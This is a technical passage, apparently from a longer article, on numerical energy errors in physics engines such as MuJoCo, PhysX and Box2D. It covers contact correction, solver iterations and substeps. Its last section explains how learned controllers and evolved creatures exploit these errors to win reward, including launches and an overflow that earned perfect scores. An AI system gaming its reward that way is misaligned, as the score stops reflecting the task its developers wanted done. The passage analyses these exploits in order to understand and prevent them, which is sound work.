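PhysX calls this limit the maximum depenetration velocity, and ODE has a similar setting for contacts. With a cap of 1 metre per second, a correction can throw a body at most 5 centimetres upwards, whatever the timestep or overlap depth. A single correction can still add energy to a 1-kilogram body, but no more than 0.5 joules.

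The limit also affects how long the bodies overlap. Removing 5 centimetres of overlap takes at least 50 milliseconds at 1 metre per second and half a second at 0.1 metres per second. During that time the collision geometry is wrong, and a foot inside the floor may catch on an edge it should have stepped over. The limit is therefore most useful for rare deep overlaps, while the ordinary correction handles the small ones.

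If a robot can push itself back into the overlap, each correction may add energy up to the cap, while its motors may need to supply much less energy to repeat the cycle.

### MuJoCo's time constant

MuJoCo sets a target for the acceleration of a constraint. The manual calls it the reference acceleration and compares it to Baumgarte stabilisation, with the difference that it enters the optimisation problem from which the solver finds the force:

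a_ref = −bv − kr.

Here r is the position error, negative for an overlap, and v is its rate of change. The solver targets a mixture of two accelerations, d × a_ref + (1 − d) × a_free, where a_free is the acceleration without the constraint force. The impedance d lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly the constraint can act.

Users normally choose b and k through a setting called solref, which consists of a time constant T and a damping ratio ζ. Its default is 0.02 seconds and 1. When the impedance is constant, the scaling formulas in the MuJoCo manual reduce the motion of a single constraint to

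acceleration + (2/T)v + r/(T²ζ²) = (1 − d) × a_free.

This describes a damped spring whose natural frequency is 1/(Tζ). The timestep does not appear, so shortening it no longer makes the push harder. With ζ = 1 and no gravity, a body that starts with a given overlap reaches a top speed of depth/(eT), where e ≈ 2.72. For an overlap of 5 centimetres and the default time constant, this is 0.92 metres per second. The spring would then have to pull on the body to slow it down, but a contact cannot pull, so the body keeps that speed.

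The table compares the methods for this overlap, with a 1-kilogram body at rest and no gravity. The ODE row uses the spring and damper with k/b = 15.

| Method | Speed left at 60 steps per second (m/s) | Speed left at 240 steps per second (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Baumgarte, β = 0.2 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| ODE parameters from a fixed spring and damper | at most 0.60 | at most 0.71 |
| Baumgarte with a cap of 1 m/s | 0.60 | 1.00 |
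| Separate position correction | 0 | 0 |
| MuJoCo's default solref, older integrators | 0.75 | 0.97 |

A longer time constant makes the push gentler but the floor softer. With an impedance of 0.95, a body at rest under gravity sinks 0.2 millimetres at T = 0.02 and 0.8 millimetres at T = 0.04, whatever its mass. A body landing at 3 metres per second sinks about 2.2 centimetres with the shorter time constant and twice as far with the longer one.

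### The refsafe guard

A short time constant makes the constraint stiff, and the older integrators can then become unstable. MuJoCo has a guard called refsafe, which is on by default. Under the older integrators, its rule is that the time constant must be at least twice the timestep:

T ≥ 2h.

If a user enters a smaller value, the engine uses 2h instead (MuJoCo). At 60 steps per second, this raises the default of 20 milliseconds to 33, so the 60-hertz value in the last row of the table is lower.

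Under the stability condition for joint controllers, a constraint with damping ratio ζ = 1 becomes unstable when T falls below about 1.2h, so the guard leaves a reasonable margin. But the guard ignores ζ. At T = 2h, the condition fails for ζ below about 0.35, so a constraint that a user has made very bouncy can pass the guard and still be unstable.

The discrete integrator has a different rule. It evaluates the constraint's spring and damper at the end of the step, which makes them stable at any timestep. The remaining danger is a rebound. A body that arrives at speed u can sink by at most hu before the engine detects the contact. With an implicit spring it then leaves at a speed proportional to

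u(h²/(T²ζ²) − 1),

which is positive only if Tζ is shorter than h. Under this integrator, refsafe therefore replaces the spring of any contact or joint limit with

Tζ < h.

The replacement is the stiffest spring that does not rebound at that timestep, with the damping ratio the user chose (MuJoCo). Equality constraints, such as welds and loop joints, keep the user's values, as do all constraints when refsafe is off. With refsafe off, the engine removes the whole error in one step as T approaches zero. The tradeoff for this stability is extra damping in the constraint response, which grows with h/T.

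Neither guard prevents an existing overlap from launching a body. With ζ = 1 and an impedance close to 1, the shortest time constant that either guard allows still gives the body a speed of depth/(4h), the same as with β = 0.25. For a 5-centimetre overlap at 240 steps per second, that is 3 metres per second. Avoiding such launches requires a time constant longer than this minimum.

Solref also has a direct format, where users enter stiffness and damping as negative numbers. Zero damping then specifies a perfectly elastic contact, but under the older integrators the contact can return more energy than it receives. With a stiffness of 10,000 per second squared and a 5-millisecond timestep, z is 0.5, and the bounce formula gives a gain of up to 6.7 per cent per impact.

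The direct format has no time constant, so the older guard appears to have nothing to limit. Users can end up with this format without choosing it. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, the Newton engine passes the stiffness and damping of joint limits to MuJoCo as negative numbers, which is the direct format. It converts contact settings into a time constant and damping ratio, and uses 0.02 and 1 if either setting is zero or negative. The guard could therefore protect a model's contacts but not its joint limits.

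Contacts between two objects can also change format. MuJoCo usually averages the two objects' settings, but if either uses the direct format and neither has priority, it takes the smaller of each pair of numbers (MuJoCo). Direct values are negative, so MuJoCo selects them over time-constant values. A direct setting on one object can therefore switch all its ordinary contacts to the direct format.

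### A regulariser close to zero

Even a sensible solref can fail if the engine misjudges how easily a constraint moves. MuJoCo makes each constraint soft by adding a number R, the regulariser, to A, the acceleration that a unit of constraint force produces. For a single constraint, the formula is

R = Â(1 − d)/d.

Â is an estimate of A. The compiler computes it once, from the model's initial pose, to avoid calculating A in every step. The estimate also averages over directions and treats the bodies as moving independently. According to the MuJoCo manual, the errors are usually modest, but they can become large for long chains far from the initial pose or for bodies whose inertia differs greatly between directions.

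Suppose the user sets d = 0.95 and the true value of A is 1 per kilogram, but the estimate is 0.01. R is then 0.0005 instead of 0.05, and the constraint behaves as if d were 0.9995. In severe cases the estimate is nearly zero, so R almost vanishes, the constraint becomes practically infinitely hard, and the simulation can diverge.

A loop joint made from two connect constraints shows why R matters. The two constraints impose six conditions, but a hinge removes only five degrees of freedom. Pushing the two connection points apart along the hinge axis produces no motion, so A is zero for this combination of forces and only R limits their size. If a small error in the model makes the points' reference accelerations differ by 0.5 m/s², an R of 0.05 gives forces of about 5 newtons. If R is 100,000 times smaller, the forces reach about 500,000 newtons. These forces should cancel, but rounding errors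 or a slight change of geometry can leave a remainder large enough to throw the linkage.

The diagexact option, added in MuJoCo 3.9.0 in May 2026 (MuJoCo), replaces the estimate with the exact value for each constraint in the current pose, which removes all three sources of error. Users have to switch it on, and it adds a modest amount of computation for every active constraint. The extra computation is negligible with the PGS solver, which needs the same quantities anyway.

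Diagexact does not change the impedance or time constant the user chose. Under the discrete integrator, its calculation also omits the coupling that tendons and deformable bodies add to the effective inertia. The manual tells users to treat impedances in such models as approximate.

### Stopping a body at the surface

Engines can avoid some of these corrections by acting before bodies overlap. With its optional speculative contacts, MuJoCo sweeps each shape along its current velocity to calculate when in the step it will hit something. If the impact comes after a fraction t of the step, the solver removes a fraction 1 − t of the approach speed (MuJoCo).

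The foot from the first section was 3 millimetres above the floor and moving at 2 metres per second, with a 5-millisecond timestep. It would travel 10 millimetres in one step, so t is 0.3. The solver removes 70 per cent of its speed. At the remaining 0.6 metres per second, the foot travels 3 millimetres and ends the step on the surface, with no overlap to correct.

Rapier, another engine, can divide the timestep into substeps around fast collisions. Rapier's *integration parameters* lists defaults of one substep per timestep and a minimum substep length of 1/6,000 second. It warns that a very small minimum may itself cause numerical instability.

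These methods help when bodies approach each other quickly, but they can't repair a starting pose in which bodies already overlap. MuJoCo's version can also trigger contact sensors one step early, and it doesn't support height fields, which are often used to model the rough ground that legged robots train on.

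## What happens when the constraint solver stops too early

The examples so far assumed that the constraint solver finds the exact forces, but many engines start with a guess, improve it in sweeps, and stop after a fixed number, whether or not the forces are right. Games typically use 4 to 8 sweeps, according to Box2D (2024), the website of Catto's two-dimensional physics engine. Bullet can also return an unfinished solution when it reaches its limit, and *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) warns that this can make a simulation less robust.

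### Two sweeps on a stack of two boxes

Projected Gauss-Seidel (PGS), the most common method, corrects one constraint at a time. For a contact without friction, one correction has four steps:

1. Compute the speed c at which the two surfaces separate. A negative c means that they are approaching each other.
2. Calculate the change in impulse that would bring c to zero. This is −c/a, where a is the change in separation speed that one unit of impulse produces.
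3. Add this change to the contact's total impulse. If the total becomes negative, set it to zero, because a contact cannot pull.
4. Apply the actual change in impulse to the velocities of both bodies, and move on to the next contact.

Only the total impulse has to stay positive, so a later sweep can undo part of an impulse that was too large. According to Box2D, this is crucial for avoiding jitter.

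Suppose two 1-kilogram boxes are stacked on the floor. In a 10-millisecond timestep, gravity gives each box a downward speed of about 0.1 metres per second, which the contacts have to cancel. The floor should supply an impulse of 0.2 newton-seconds (N s), and the lower box should pass 0.1 N s to the upper one. PGS starts with both impulses at zero and solves the floor contact first.

| Correction | Change in impulse (N s) | Lower box (m/s) | Upper box (m/s) | Kinetic energy (J) |
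|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| Sweep 1, floor | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.005 |
| Sweep 1, between boxes | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Sweep 2, floor | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.00125 |
| Sweep 2, between boxes | 0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 | 0.000625 |

The floor contact stops the lower box, but the upper box then pushes it down again. After two sweeps, the floor has supplied an impulse of 0.15 N s instead of the 0.2 N s needed to stop both boxes, so they still sink at a quarter of their original speed.

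### Heavy loads, long chains and closed loops

Each sweep leaves a fraction m₂/(m₁ + m₂) of the sinking speed, where m₁ is the mass of the lower box and m₂ that of the upper one. With equal masses the fraction is a half. If the upper box is lighter by a ratio of 1 to 99, one sweep removes 99 per cent of the sinking speed. If the heavy box is on top, each sweep removes only 1 per cent, and ten sweeps leave 90 per cent of the speed. The floor contact reacts only to the momentum of the light box, so each sweep accounts for only a small part of the heavy load.

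Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, tested a 1,000-kilogram cube stacked on a 1-gram cube. The solvers that treat one contact at a time reached their limit of 10,000 iterations without converging, and the resulting motion was unrealistic. This matches the formula, according to which 10,000 sweeps would remove only about 1 per cent of the error. Solvers that treat all the contacts together handled this stack. Carpentier, Le Lidec and Montaut (2024), in *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation*, used their own solver, which also treats the contacts together, to handle a stack of 15 cubes whose masses rose from 1 kilogram at the bottom to 10,000 kilograms at the top.

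The solver converges slowly on long chains, even when all the masses are equal, because each correction directly affects only the neighbouring bodies. In a stack of n equal boxes, each sweep multiplies the slowest-fading error by about cos²(90°/n). Halving this error takes 28 sweeps with ten boxes and 112 with twenty. The same calculation applies to the stretch of a chain hanging from a fixed point. A heavy weight at the lower end slows convergence further.

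In a closed loop, correcting one joint moves the two links that meet there and disturbs the joints on either side, and the disturbances travel round the loop back to the first joint. Loops and feet with several contact points often have more constraints than the motion requires, so many different sets of forces produce the same motion. In the tests by Le Lidec and colleagues, PGS applied sideways forces at the four contact points of a cube at rest, which stretched the cube without moving it. Such forces don't affect the motion as long as they cancel.

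### Why an unfinished solve need not add energy

In the table, the kinetic energy falls with every correction. This is true of any frictionless system if the contacts only have to stop the bodies from approaching, with no stabilisation term and no bounce.

Let v₀ be the velocities that the bodies would have at the end of the step without any constraint forces, and p the list of constraint impulses. The final velocities are then

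v = v₀ + M⁻¹Jᵀp.

Substituting this into the kinetic energy gives

½vᵀMv = ½v₀ᵀMv₀ + [½pᵀAp + pᵀJv₀], with A = JM⁻¹Jᵀ.

The bracket is the change in kinetic energy caused by the impulses. PGS minimises this quantity, and Le Lidec and colleagues give the same expression as the objective of the contact problem. Each PGS correction sets one impulse to its best allowed value while the others stay fixed, so the bracket never increases. If the solver starts from zero impulses, the bracket starts at zero, so the kinetic energy cannot exceed what it would have been without contact forces, however early the solver stops.

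In the example, the impulses after the first sweep are 0.1 and 0.05 N s, and the bracket is −0.0075 joules, which is the fall from 0.01 to 0.0025 joules in the table.

The argument also holds for soft constraints. MuJoCo adds the positive regulariser R to A, which adds ½pᵀRp to the objective, so an objective of zero or less still means the kinetic energy has not risen. But the argument does not account for errors already present in v₀, such as those from an unstable damper or an explicit gyroscopic term.

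### How the protection fails

A stabilisation term breaks the first assumption because it requires bodies to separate at a target speed. If u is the list of target speeds, PGS minimises ½pᵀAp + pᵀ(Jv₀ − u), and the kinetic energy can rise by as much as pᵀu. Stopping early does not necessarily add more energy. Suppose gravity is off and the lower of the two boxes overlaps the floor and must rise at 0.6 metres per second. A complete solve moves both boxes up at that speed and adds 0.36 joules. A single sweep moves them up at 0.3 metres per second and adds 0.09 joules, but it removes less of the overlap.

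Some solvers remove the added speed in a second solve, called relaxation. The engine solves with the stabilisation term, moves the bodies, and solves again without the term. Because the solver allows the total impulse to shrink, the second solve can remove the upward push before the next step begins. According to Box2D, relaxation takes a lot of computation but improves the simulation dramatically.

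A warm start can inject energy even without a stabilisation term. It begins the solve with the impulses from the previous step, which are usually close to the right ones when contacts persist. Suppose a 9.9-kilogram body stands on a 0.1-kilogram foot while a 495-newton force presses down on the body. Once the contact forces have settled, the force is removed. The stored impulses still include the part that opposed it, so the warm start gives the body an upward speed of 0.5 metres per second. PGS removes only 1 per cent of the excess upward speed per sweep. After ten sweeps, the body and foot still rise at 0.45 metres per second, with about 1 joule of kinetic energy. Without any contact forces, they would have had 0.05 joules.

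The argument fails for friction because the limit on the friction impulse depends on another unknown. At each contact, the friction impulse cannot exceed the friction coefficient times the normal impulse, which pushes the surfaces apart. In the version of PGS that Le Lidec and colleagues describe for the full friction law, the solver updates the normal impulse, then cuts the friction impulse back to the new limit. If the limit has fallen since the last sweep, this cut can raise the energy.

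For example, suppose a 1-kilogram block slides to the right at 1 metre per second on top of an equal block. The lower block rests on a slippery floor and touches a wall on its right. In each sweep, the solver visits the wall before the friction contact. The first sweep applies a friction impulse of 0.2 N s, which slows the upper block and pushes the lower one towards the wall. In the second sweep, the wall pushes back with 0.2 N s. Another contact has since lifted the upper block, so the friction limit is zero and the solver removes the friction impulse. This returns the upper block to 1 metre per second and leaves the lower one moving away from the wall at 0.2 metres per second. If the solver stops here, the blocks' horizontal motion has 0.52 joules of kinetic energy instead of 0.5. A third sweep would remove the wall's impulse. The tests by Le Lidec and colleagues do not isolate this effect,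 so it's unclear how often it matters for a walking robot.

MuJoCo and Drake, another robot simulator, avoid the moving limit by optimising normal force and friction together, so the energy argument holds with friction too. However, even a complete solve makes sliding bodies separate slightly. Le Lidec and colleagues cite a gap equal to the timestep times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed, which is 5 millimetres for a 10-millisecond timestep, a coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 1 metre per second. In their test, a sliding cube began to bounce, and its energy differed clearly from the correct curve. The model turns some of the sliding motion into upward motion without adding to the total energy. The MuJoCo manual calls such effects undesirable but numerically small, and argues that real, soft materials also push a body up slightly as it starts to slide.

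### Leftover overlap

An unfinished solve can also leave bodies still approaching each other at the end of a step, and they will then overlap. Warm starting limits this by spreading the solution over several steps, which delays the correction.

Take the 9.9-kilogram body on its light foot again, with no press and no stabilisation term. Ten sweeps leave a fraction R = 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, of the error. If the previous impulses are reused, they repeat the last change in velocity. When w is the common velocity after one step and w₋ the velocity one step earlier, the next velocity is

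w′ = R(2w − w₋).

If the body starts at rest and the first step has no stored impulses, it sinks for nine steps, or 90 milliseconds, to a depth of 1.5 centimetres. It then rises at up to 0.14 metres per second before settling about 1 centimetre deep. The hard floor behaves like a soft, damped spring. As the body rises, the floor does work on it that a rigid floor could not do, although here the body never regains its original height. A stabilisation term would also turn this overlap into separation speed, as in the earlier examples.

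### The solvers in MuJoCo

To guard against a bad warm start, MuJoCo evaluates the objective for the previous step's forces and for zero force before solving, and starts from whichever gives the lower value. In the press example, the old forces would raise the kinetic energy by 1.2 joules, so a solver with this rule would start from zero. After ten sweeps of PGS, the body would then sink at 0.09 metres per second instead of rising at 0.45.

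For PGS without stabilisation terms, this rule restores the energy guarantee, because the bracketed term is already zero or less at any starting point with a lower objective than zero force. With MuJoCo's usual target accelerations, the rule guarantees only that the objective starts no higher than it would with zero force.

Users can choose between three solvers:

- Newton, the default, uses second derivatives and solves for the coupling between all the constraints in each iteration. The manual says that it "appears to be better in every way" than PGS.
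- CG, the conjugate gradient method, also improves all the accelerations together. Its iterations are simpler and it needs no setup.
- PGS used to be the default. According to the manual, ten sweeps give results that are practically indistinguishable from the exact solution for typical robots.

The claim about ten sweeps fits a robot whose parts have similar masses, but it can fail when the masses differ greatly, as with the body on the light foot. Newton and CG solve for accelerations and minimise a different objective, so the energy argument for PGS does not directly cover stopping them early. They are less likely to need that protection, because they usually get close to the solution in a few iterations.

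MuJoCo's developers have also made PGS faster this year. Since May, PGS has processed the constraints in pseudo-random order, which improved performance by about 20 per cent, according to MuJoCo's changelog. In July they added momentum, which pushes each update to the forces further in the direction of previous updates, and PGS now needs about half as many iterations. Momentum can overshoot, so the objective may rise during a sweep. The developers included a rule that resets the momentum, but the proof for plain PGS does not automatically apply to the faster version.

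Newton and CG can now also stop before their first iteration. They calculate an upper bound on how far the warm start is from the best solution, and skip the solve if the bound is small enough. This early stop depends on how accurate the forces are, unlike a fixed limit on sweeps. The fwdinv option recalculates the forces from the final accelerations and records the difference, which helps users find solves that ended too soon.

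In older versions of MuJoCo, warm starts made the computed forces more accurate when the simulation was paused than when it was running. Every call to the function that computes the forces saved a better starting point for the next call. The viewer called this function repeatedly while paused, so the forces on screen kept converging. MuJoCo now saves the starting point only at the end of a full timestep (MuJoCo).

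MuJoCo's optional no-slip pass can undo some of the main solver's work. Soft constraints let a loaded foot creep sideways, so the pass solves the friction forces again as if friction were perfectly hard, leaving the normal forces unchanged. The combined result no longer minimises a single objective, and according to the manual, the pass can occasionally cause instability in models with many interacting contacts.

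### Results on robots

Tests by Le Lidec and colleagues show when unfinished solves matter. They reimplemented the solvers of several engines in one program, so the differences come from the algorithms rather than the rest of each engine. PGS quickly reached moderate accuracy on both a small four-legged robot and a humanoid with 32 joints, but on the humanoid it stalled before reaching high accuracy. Solvers that treat all contacts together needed fewer iterations, but each iteration took more computation. Warm starting removed much of the difference in speed.

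In a walking test on flat ground with good grip, the choice of solver hardly affected the four-legged robot's speed. On slippery ground with bumps of about 10 centimetres, PGS occasionally failed to converge within 10,000 iterations. The test measured accuracy, so it does not show whether these failures added energy.

The 2026 pendulum and four-bar tests described earlier, which included GPU engines, don't settle this either. They found energy gains in Genesis and MuJoCo Warp, but neither test traced the gains to an unfinished solve.

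### More iterations or more substeps

With a fixed amount of computation, an engine can either make ten sweeps in one timestep or divide the timestep into ten substeps with one sweep each. The formula for w′ shows why the substeps usually win. The body on the light foot finally settles at a depth of

gh²R/(1 − R),

where g is the acceleration of gravity. Ten sweeps in a 10-millisecond step leave it 9.5 millimetres deep. Ten substeps of 1 millisecond leave it only 1 millimetre deep. For small n, n sweeps reduce the depth by roughly a factor of n, while n substeps reduce it by roughly n², because gravity moves a body only a hundredth as far in a tenth of the time.

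Macklin, Storey and colleagues measured a gap of the same size in *Small Steps in Physics Simulation* (2019). They hung a chain of 20 particles under gravity and attached a weight that raised the mass ratio to 100,000. With 100 iterations per step, the end of the chain was up to 322 metres out of place. With 100 substeps, the error was 3.2 metres, a hundredfold improvement. The unstretched chain was only 20 centimetres long, so neither result is usable.

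The results were more useful at less extreme ratios. With a weight on a chain of rigid bodies and a mass ratio of 1,000, they found:

| Method | Computing time per frame | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step, 100 iterations | 4 ms | joints visibly separate |
| 1 step, 500 iterations | 17 ms | chain still stretches |
| 100 substeps, 1 iteration each | 6 ms | chain stays stiff and stable |

A stack of capsules under a heavy box also collapsed with 100 iterations but stood with 100 substeps. Macklin and colleagues limited the computation by detecting collisions once per frame and reusing the contacts in every substep. If a body changes course within a frame, the simulator can therefore miss a collision until the next frame.

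Their solver uses extended position-based dynamics (XPBD). XPBD first moves the bodies as if there were no constraints. It then shifts their positions to satisfy one constraint after another, and finally divides each body's total movement by the timestep to get its velocity. The original method, by Macklin, Müller and Chentanez, in *XPBD*, removed a fault of its predecessor, in which a constraint's stiffness depended on the timestep and the number of iterations. The version with substeps corrects each constraint once per substep. For a constraint error C, the impulse-like correction is

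−C/(s + α),

where s measures how easily the constraint moves the bodies and α is its softness, scaled for the timestep. Even a perfectly hard constraint, with α = 0, remained stable in the tests. Semi-implicit Euler with explicit springs quickly diverged on the same hanging cloth at the same number of substeps.

Implicit methods damp motion less at short timesteps, so the cloth also kept more of its energy with 40 substeps than with 40 iterations. Macklin and colleagues recommend adding damping explicitly where the model needs it. They also warn that errors in velocity-dependent forces, such as damping, shrink only in proportion to the timestep, not its square. Like PhysX, their solver caps the speed at which overlapping bodies separate.

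PhysX has a related method called temporal Gauss-Seidel (TGS). According to Box2D, it replaces iterations with substeps but does not search for new contacts in each one. The engine stores the position of each contact point on both bodies. As the bodies move, it recalculates the distance between these two points and uses it in the next sweep. Catto considers the name misleading because TGS still solves the constraints with PGS. He thinks the important idea is the contact point update, which takes little computation.

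Erin Catto compared eight solvers in his test program Solver2D, at 60 steps per second. Each solver had four main iterations or substeps, and some also had two extra iterations for correcting positions or relaxation. The tests included large mass ratios, deep overlaps and positions far from the origin. He chose to combine substeps, warm starting, soft constraints and relaxation in version 3 of Box2D.

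At these settings the chosen solver makes ten passes over the constraints per step, compared with six for basic PGS, so Catto suggests giving PGS eight iterations for a fairer comparison. The results are mainly videos, and he tuned every solver himself, so they are better evidence about visible stability than about energy. One solver stacked boxes stably without warm-starting any impulses by storing the points where friction had gripped and pulling them back together.

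### Rounding errors with very short steps

Many engines store numbers in single precision, with about seven significant digits, which limits how short a substep can be. Suppose an engine divides 1/60 second into 100 substeps. In the first substep, gravity moves a body at rest by about 0.3 micrometres. Near a coordinate of 10 metres, single-precision numbers are about 1 micrometre apart, so the movement rounds to zero. XPBD then computes a velocity of zero from the unchanged position, and the body hangs in the air. Macklin and colleagues describe this limit and suggest double precision for large numbers of substeps.

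When Catto tested XPBD far from the origin, objects floated. At 30 kilometres, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 2 millimetres apart, so with 240 substeps per second, a velocity calculated from positions can change only in jumps of about 0.5 metres per second. He fixed this by storing each body's movement during the step separately and adding it to the large coordinate only at the end of the step. He then made the same change to the other solvers, because substeps and position corrections have similar rounding errors.

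Rounding also affects how well a solver converges. In June 2026, MuJoCo's developers improved the convergence of the Newton and CG solvers in single precision, partly with changes first proposed for MuJoCo Warp. The changelog lists a significant speed-up for CG but no figures for the accuracy of the forces.

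## How learned controllers find and use the errors

An optimiser can end up relying on these errors without any information about the integrator or the solver, and a search over a single number is enough to show how this happens.

### A search for the best damper

Suppose a joint with an inertia of 0.01 kg m² turns at 1 rad/s. It has no motor, only a damper, and an optimiser chooses the damper's strength b to make the joint as fast as possible after 20 timesteps of 5 milliseconds. With correct physics the best choice is b = 0, because a damper can only slow the joint. But the engine holds each damping torque constant for a timestep, so every step multiplies the velocity by 1 − b/2.

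| b (N m s/rad) | Speed after 20 steps (rad/s) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.000001 |
| 3.5 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 4.5 | 87 |
| 5 | 3,300 |

The damper reduces speed for every value of b between 0 and 4, the stability limit. At b = 5, the kinetic energy grows by a factor of about 11 million in a tenth of a second.

An optimiser that starts at b = 1 and makes small changes moves b towards zero and stays there, because a wide range of very low scores separates it from the unstable values. If it starts at b = 3, stronger damping improves the score, but at first too little to notice. The score then passes 1 at b = 4 and rises more than a thousandfold before b reaches 5. On a training curve, this would look like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump, although the search itself has not changed.

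The range allowed for b matters as much as the search method. If b is limited to values between 0 and 3.5, no search can find anything better than b = 0. If the range is widened to 5, a fifth of it is unstable, and ten random tries have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one unstable value. Longer episodes also raise the reward for slight instability. At b = 4.1, the speed after 200 steps is about 17,000 rad/s.

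Training programs often vary the robot's properties so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact model, and this can accidentally take a joint past the limit. With b fixed at 3.5 and the inertia drawn uniformly between 0.008 and 0.012, about 19 per cent of the simulated robots have an unstable joint.

As with the PD-controlled joint earlier, a torque limit does not remove the problem. With b = 5 and a limit of 10 N m, the joint ends up reversing direction every step, alternating between 2.25 rad/s one way and 2.75 rad/s the other. This is still faster than it could turn with any stable damper.

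### How a policy reaches the unstable region

Most policies choose torques or target angles, not damper strengths, and the gains stay fixed. These policies can still affect how stable the simulation is, because stability also depends on the robot's pose, speed and contacts.

Folding a limb lowers its inertia, so a policy can push the hip in the earlier example past its stability limit just by bending the knee.

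A controller can keep a limb moving fast by alternating its target angle. With kp at 100 N m/rad, an inertia of 0.01 kg m² and no torque limit, moving the target by 0.5 radians makes a resting joint turn at 25 rad/s after one 5-millisecond step. The motor supplies this energy, but the fast rotation increases the Coriolis error, which adds false energy. In the earlier example of a mass on a rotating arm, the energy grows at this timestep by about 0.75 per cent per step at 10 rad/s and 6.75 per cent at 30 rad/s.

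A regular gait can make the energy errors of bounces repeat instead of partly cancelling. Suppose a gait repeats exactly every 25 control periods. Each control period is a whole number of timesteps, so a given foot strike falls at the same point within a timestep on every stride. If a strike at that point adds energy, the robot gains energy on every stride, and training can favour a rhythm that keeps the strikes there.

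Motors can also press a knee past its limit or a foot into the floor. Suppose gravity is off and an unfinished solve lets a motor push a 1-kilogram body 1 centimetre into the floor with a force of 5 newtons. The motor does 0.05 joules of work. Once it stops pushing, Baumgarte stabilisation with β = 0.2 at 240 steps per second pushes the body out at 0.48 metres per second, giving it 0.115 joules of kinetic energy. A policy that repeats this cycle gets back more than twice the energy its motor supplies.

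### How training reinforces a single launch

Many training algorithms add random noise to a policy's actions, then make actions that did better than average more likely, by an amount that grows with the difference.

Suppose 999 episodes have returns (total rewards) of about 100, give or take 10, and one accidental launch has a return of 10,000. Many programs subtract the mean from each return and divide by the standard deviation. The launch then scores about 32, and each ordinary episode scores close to −0.03. The update mostly reinforces whatever the robot did before the launch, because good and bad ordinary episodes have almost the same score.

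Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, limits the size of each update, typically by removing the incentive to raise an action's probability by more than 20 per cent. The limit applies to each action separately, so the probability of a whole sequence can grow much faster. If a launch depends on ten actions in a row, making each one 20 per cent more likely makes the sequence about six times as likely. Three such updates could raise the frequency of a launch from once in 1,000 episodes to nearly a quarter of episodes.

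How much a controller gains by launching the robot depends on how the program adds up rewards. For example, a robot's reward in every 20-millisecond control period might be its forward speed in metres per second. It could walk at 1 metre per second for ten seconds, or use a simulation error to fly forwards at 20 metres per second for one second and then lie still.

| Scoring rule | Return from walking | Return from the launch |
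|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 500 | 1,000 |
| Reward capped at 2 per control period | 500 | 100 |
| Episode ends when speed exceeds 5 m/s | 500 | at most 20 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 per control period | 99 | 790 |

Capping (clipping) the reward makes walking the better choice here. But the controller still has an incentive to exploit slow energy drift, which can reduce motor effort at an ordinary walking speed, where the reward stays below the cap.

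How well early termination works depends on the condition that ends the episode. Ending it when the robot falls is too late, because the robot has already collected a reward of 1,000 during the flight. Ending it when the robot exceeds a speed limit stops the launch almost at once. However, if most of the rewards are penalties, ending the episode early raises the return, so the controller can learn to launch the robot to trigger the limit.

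Discounting gives later rewards less weight, so it favours the fast launch over steady walking unless the launch takes too long to prepare. Five seconds of unrewarded preparation reduces the launch's discounted return from 790 to 64, below the 99 for walking.

### Evolved creatures

The earliest cases come from evolutionary search, which copies the best-scoring designs with random changes. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims used his own simulator to evolve both the bodies and the controllers of creatures built from connected blocks.

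According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Sims' simulator first used a simple Euler method. The method worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when bodies moved fast, and some swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts. Creatures selected for jumping instead exploited an error in the collision code that threw them into the air when the corners of two of their own body parts touched in a certain way.

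Water drag may explain why the parts were small. In the system Sims described in 1994, drag was proportional to a part's surface area and speed, while mass grows with volume. A part scaled down to a tenth of its length therefore has ten times as much drag for its mass, so the largest time step that keeps the damping stable is ten times smaller. The Euler method could also have amplified the vibration in other ways.

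Sims warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit energy leaks, and even rounding errors. A search confined to stable settings, like the damper search with b below 3.5, is an exception. Sims's simulator by 1994 used a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method that estimated its own error and adjusted the timestep, and it shortened a step when bodies would otherwise overlap too deeply. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims mentions a video with outtakes of unexpected cheating.

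The collection reports that the creatures moved more realistically after the exploits were patched, but it does not match each fault to a particular change. Sims is one of its authors, so the account is first-hand, but it is an anecdote published more than twenty years later and includes no energy measurements.

Odd movement alone is weak evidence of a numerical error. In Sims' early experiments on land, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, because falling gave them a high average speed. Their energy came from their starting height, as it would in reality. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring it.

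The collection's clearest example of exploiting the timestep is Cheney and colleagues' work on soft robots made of cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer timesteps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, the lowest of which sank into the ground between collision checks. The engine then pushed these cells back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

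In this case the search could change the timestep by changing the body. A cell at rest on the surface sinks by gh² in the first step, so doubling the timestep h makes it sink four times as far. If the correcting force acts like a spring of fixed stiffness, the spring then stores sixteen times as much energy. To fix the problem, the developers increased damping at the ground, raised the minimum size of the creatures and changed the timestep calculation. These fixes fit the explanation, but the account includes no separate tests of them, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

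Searches can also exploit numerical faults unrelated to the integrator. In 1997, Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Some solutions produced forces so large that the numbers overflowed and the program recorded a force of zero. The scoring rewarded low stress on the aircraft, so these solutions received perfect scores.

Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes a better-documented numerical failure. In 1999 and early 2000, they rebuilt Sims' system with MathEngine, a commercial physics engine that used a constraint solver and Baumgarte stabilisation. They usually used a timestep of 50 milliseconds. Under semi-implicit Euler, an undamped vibration at that timestep is stable only up to about six cycles per second.

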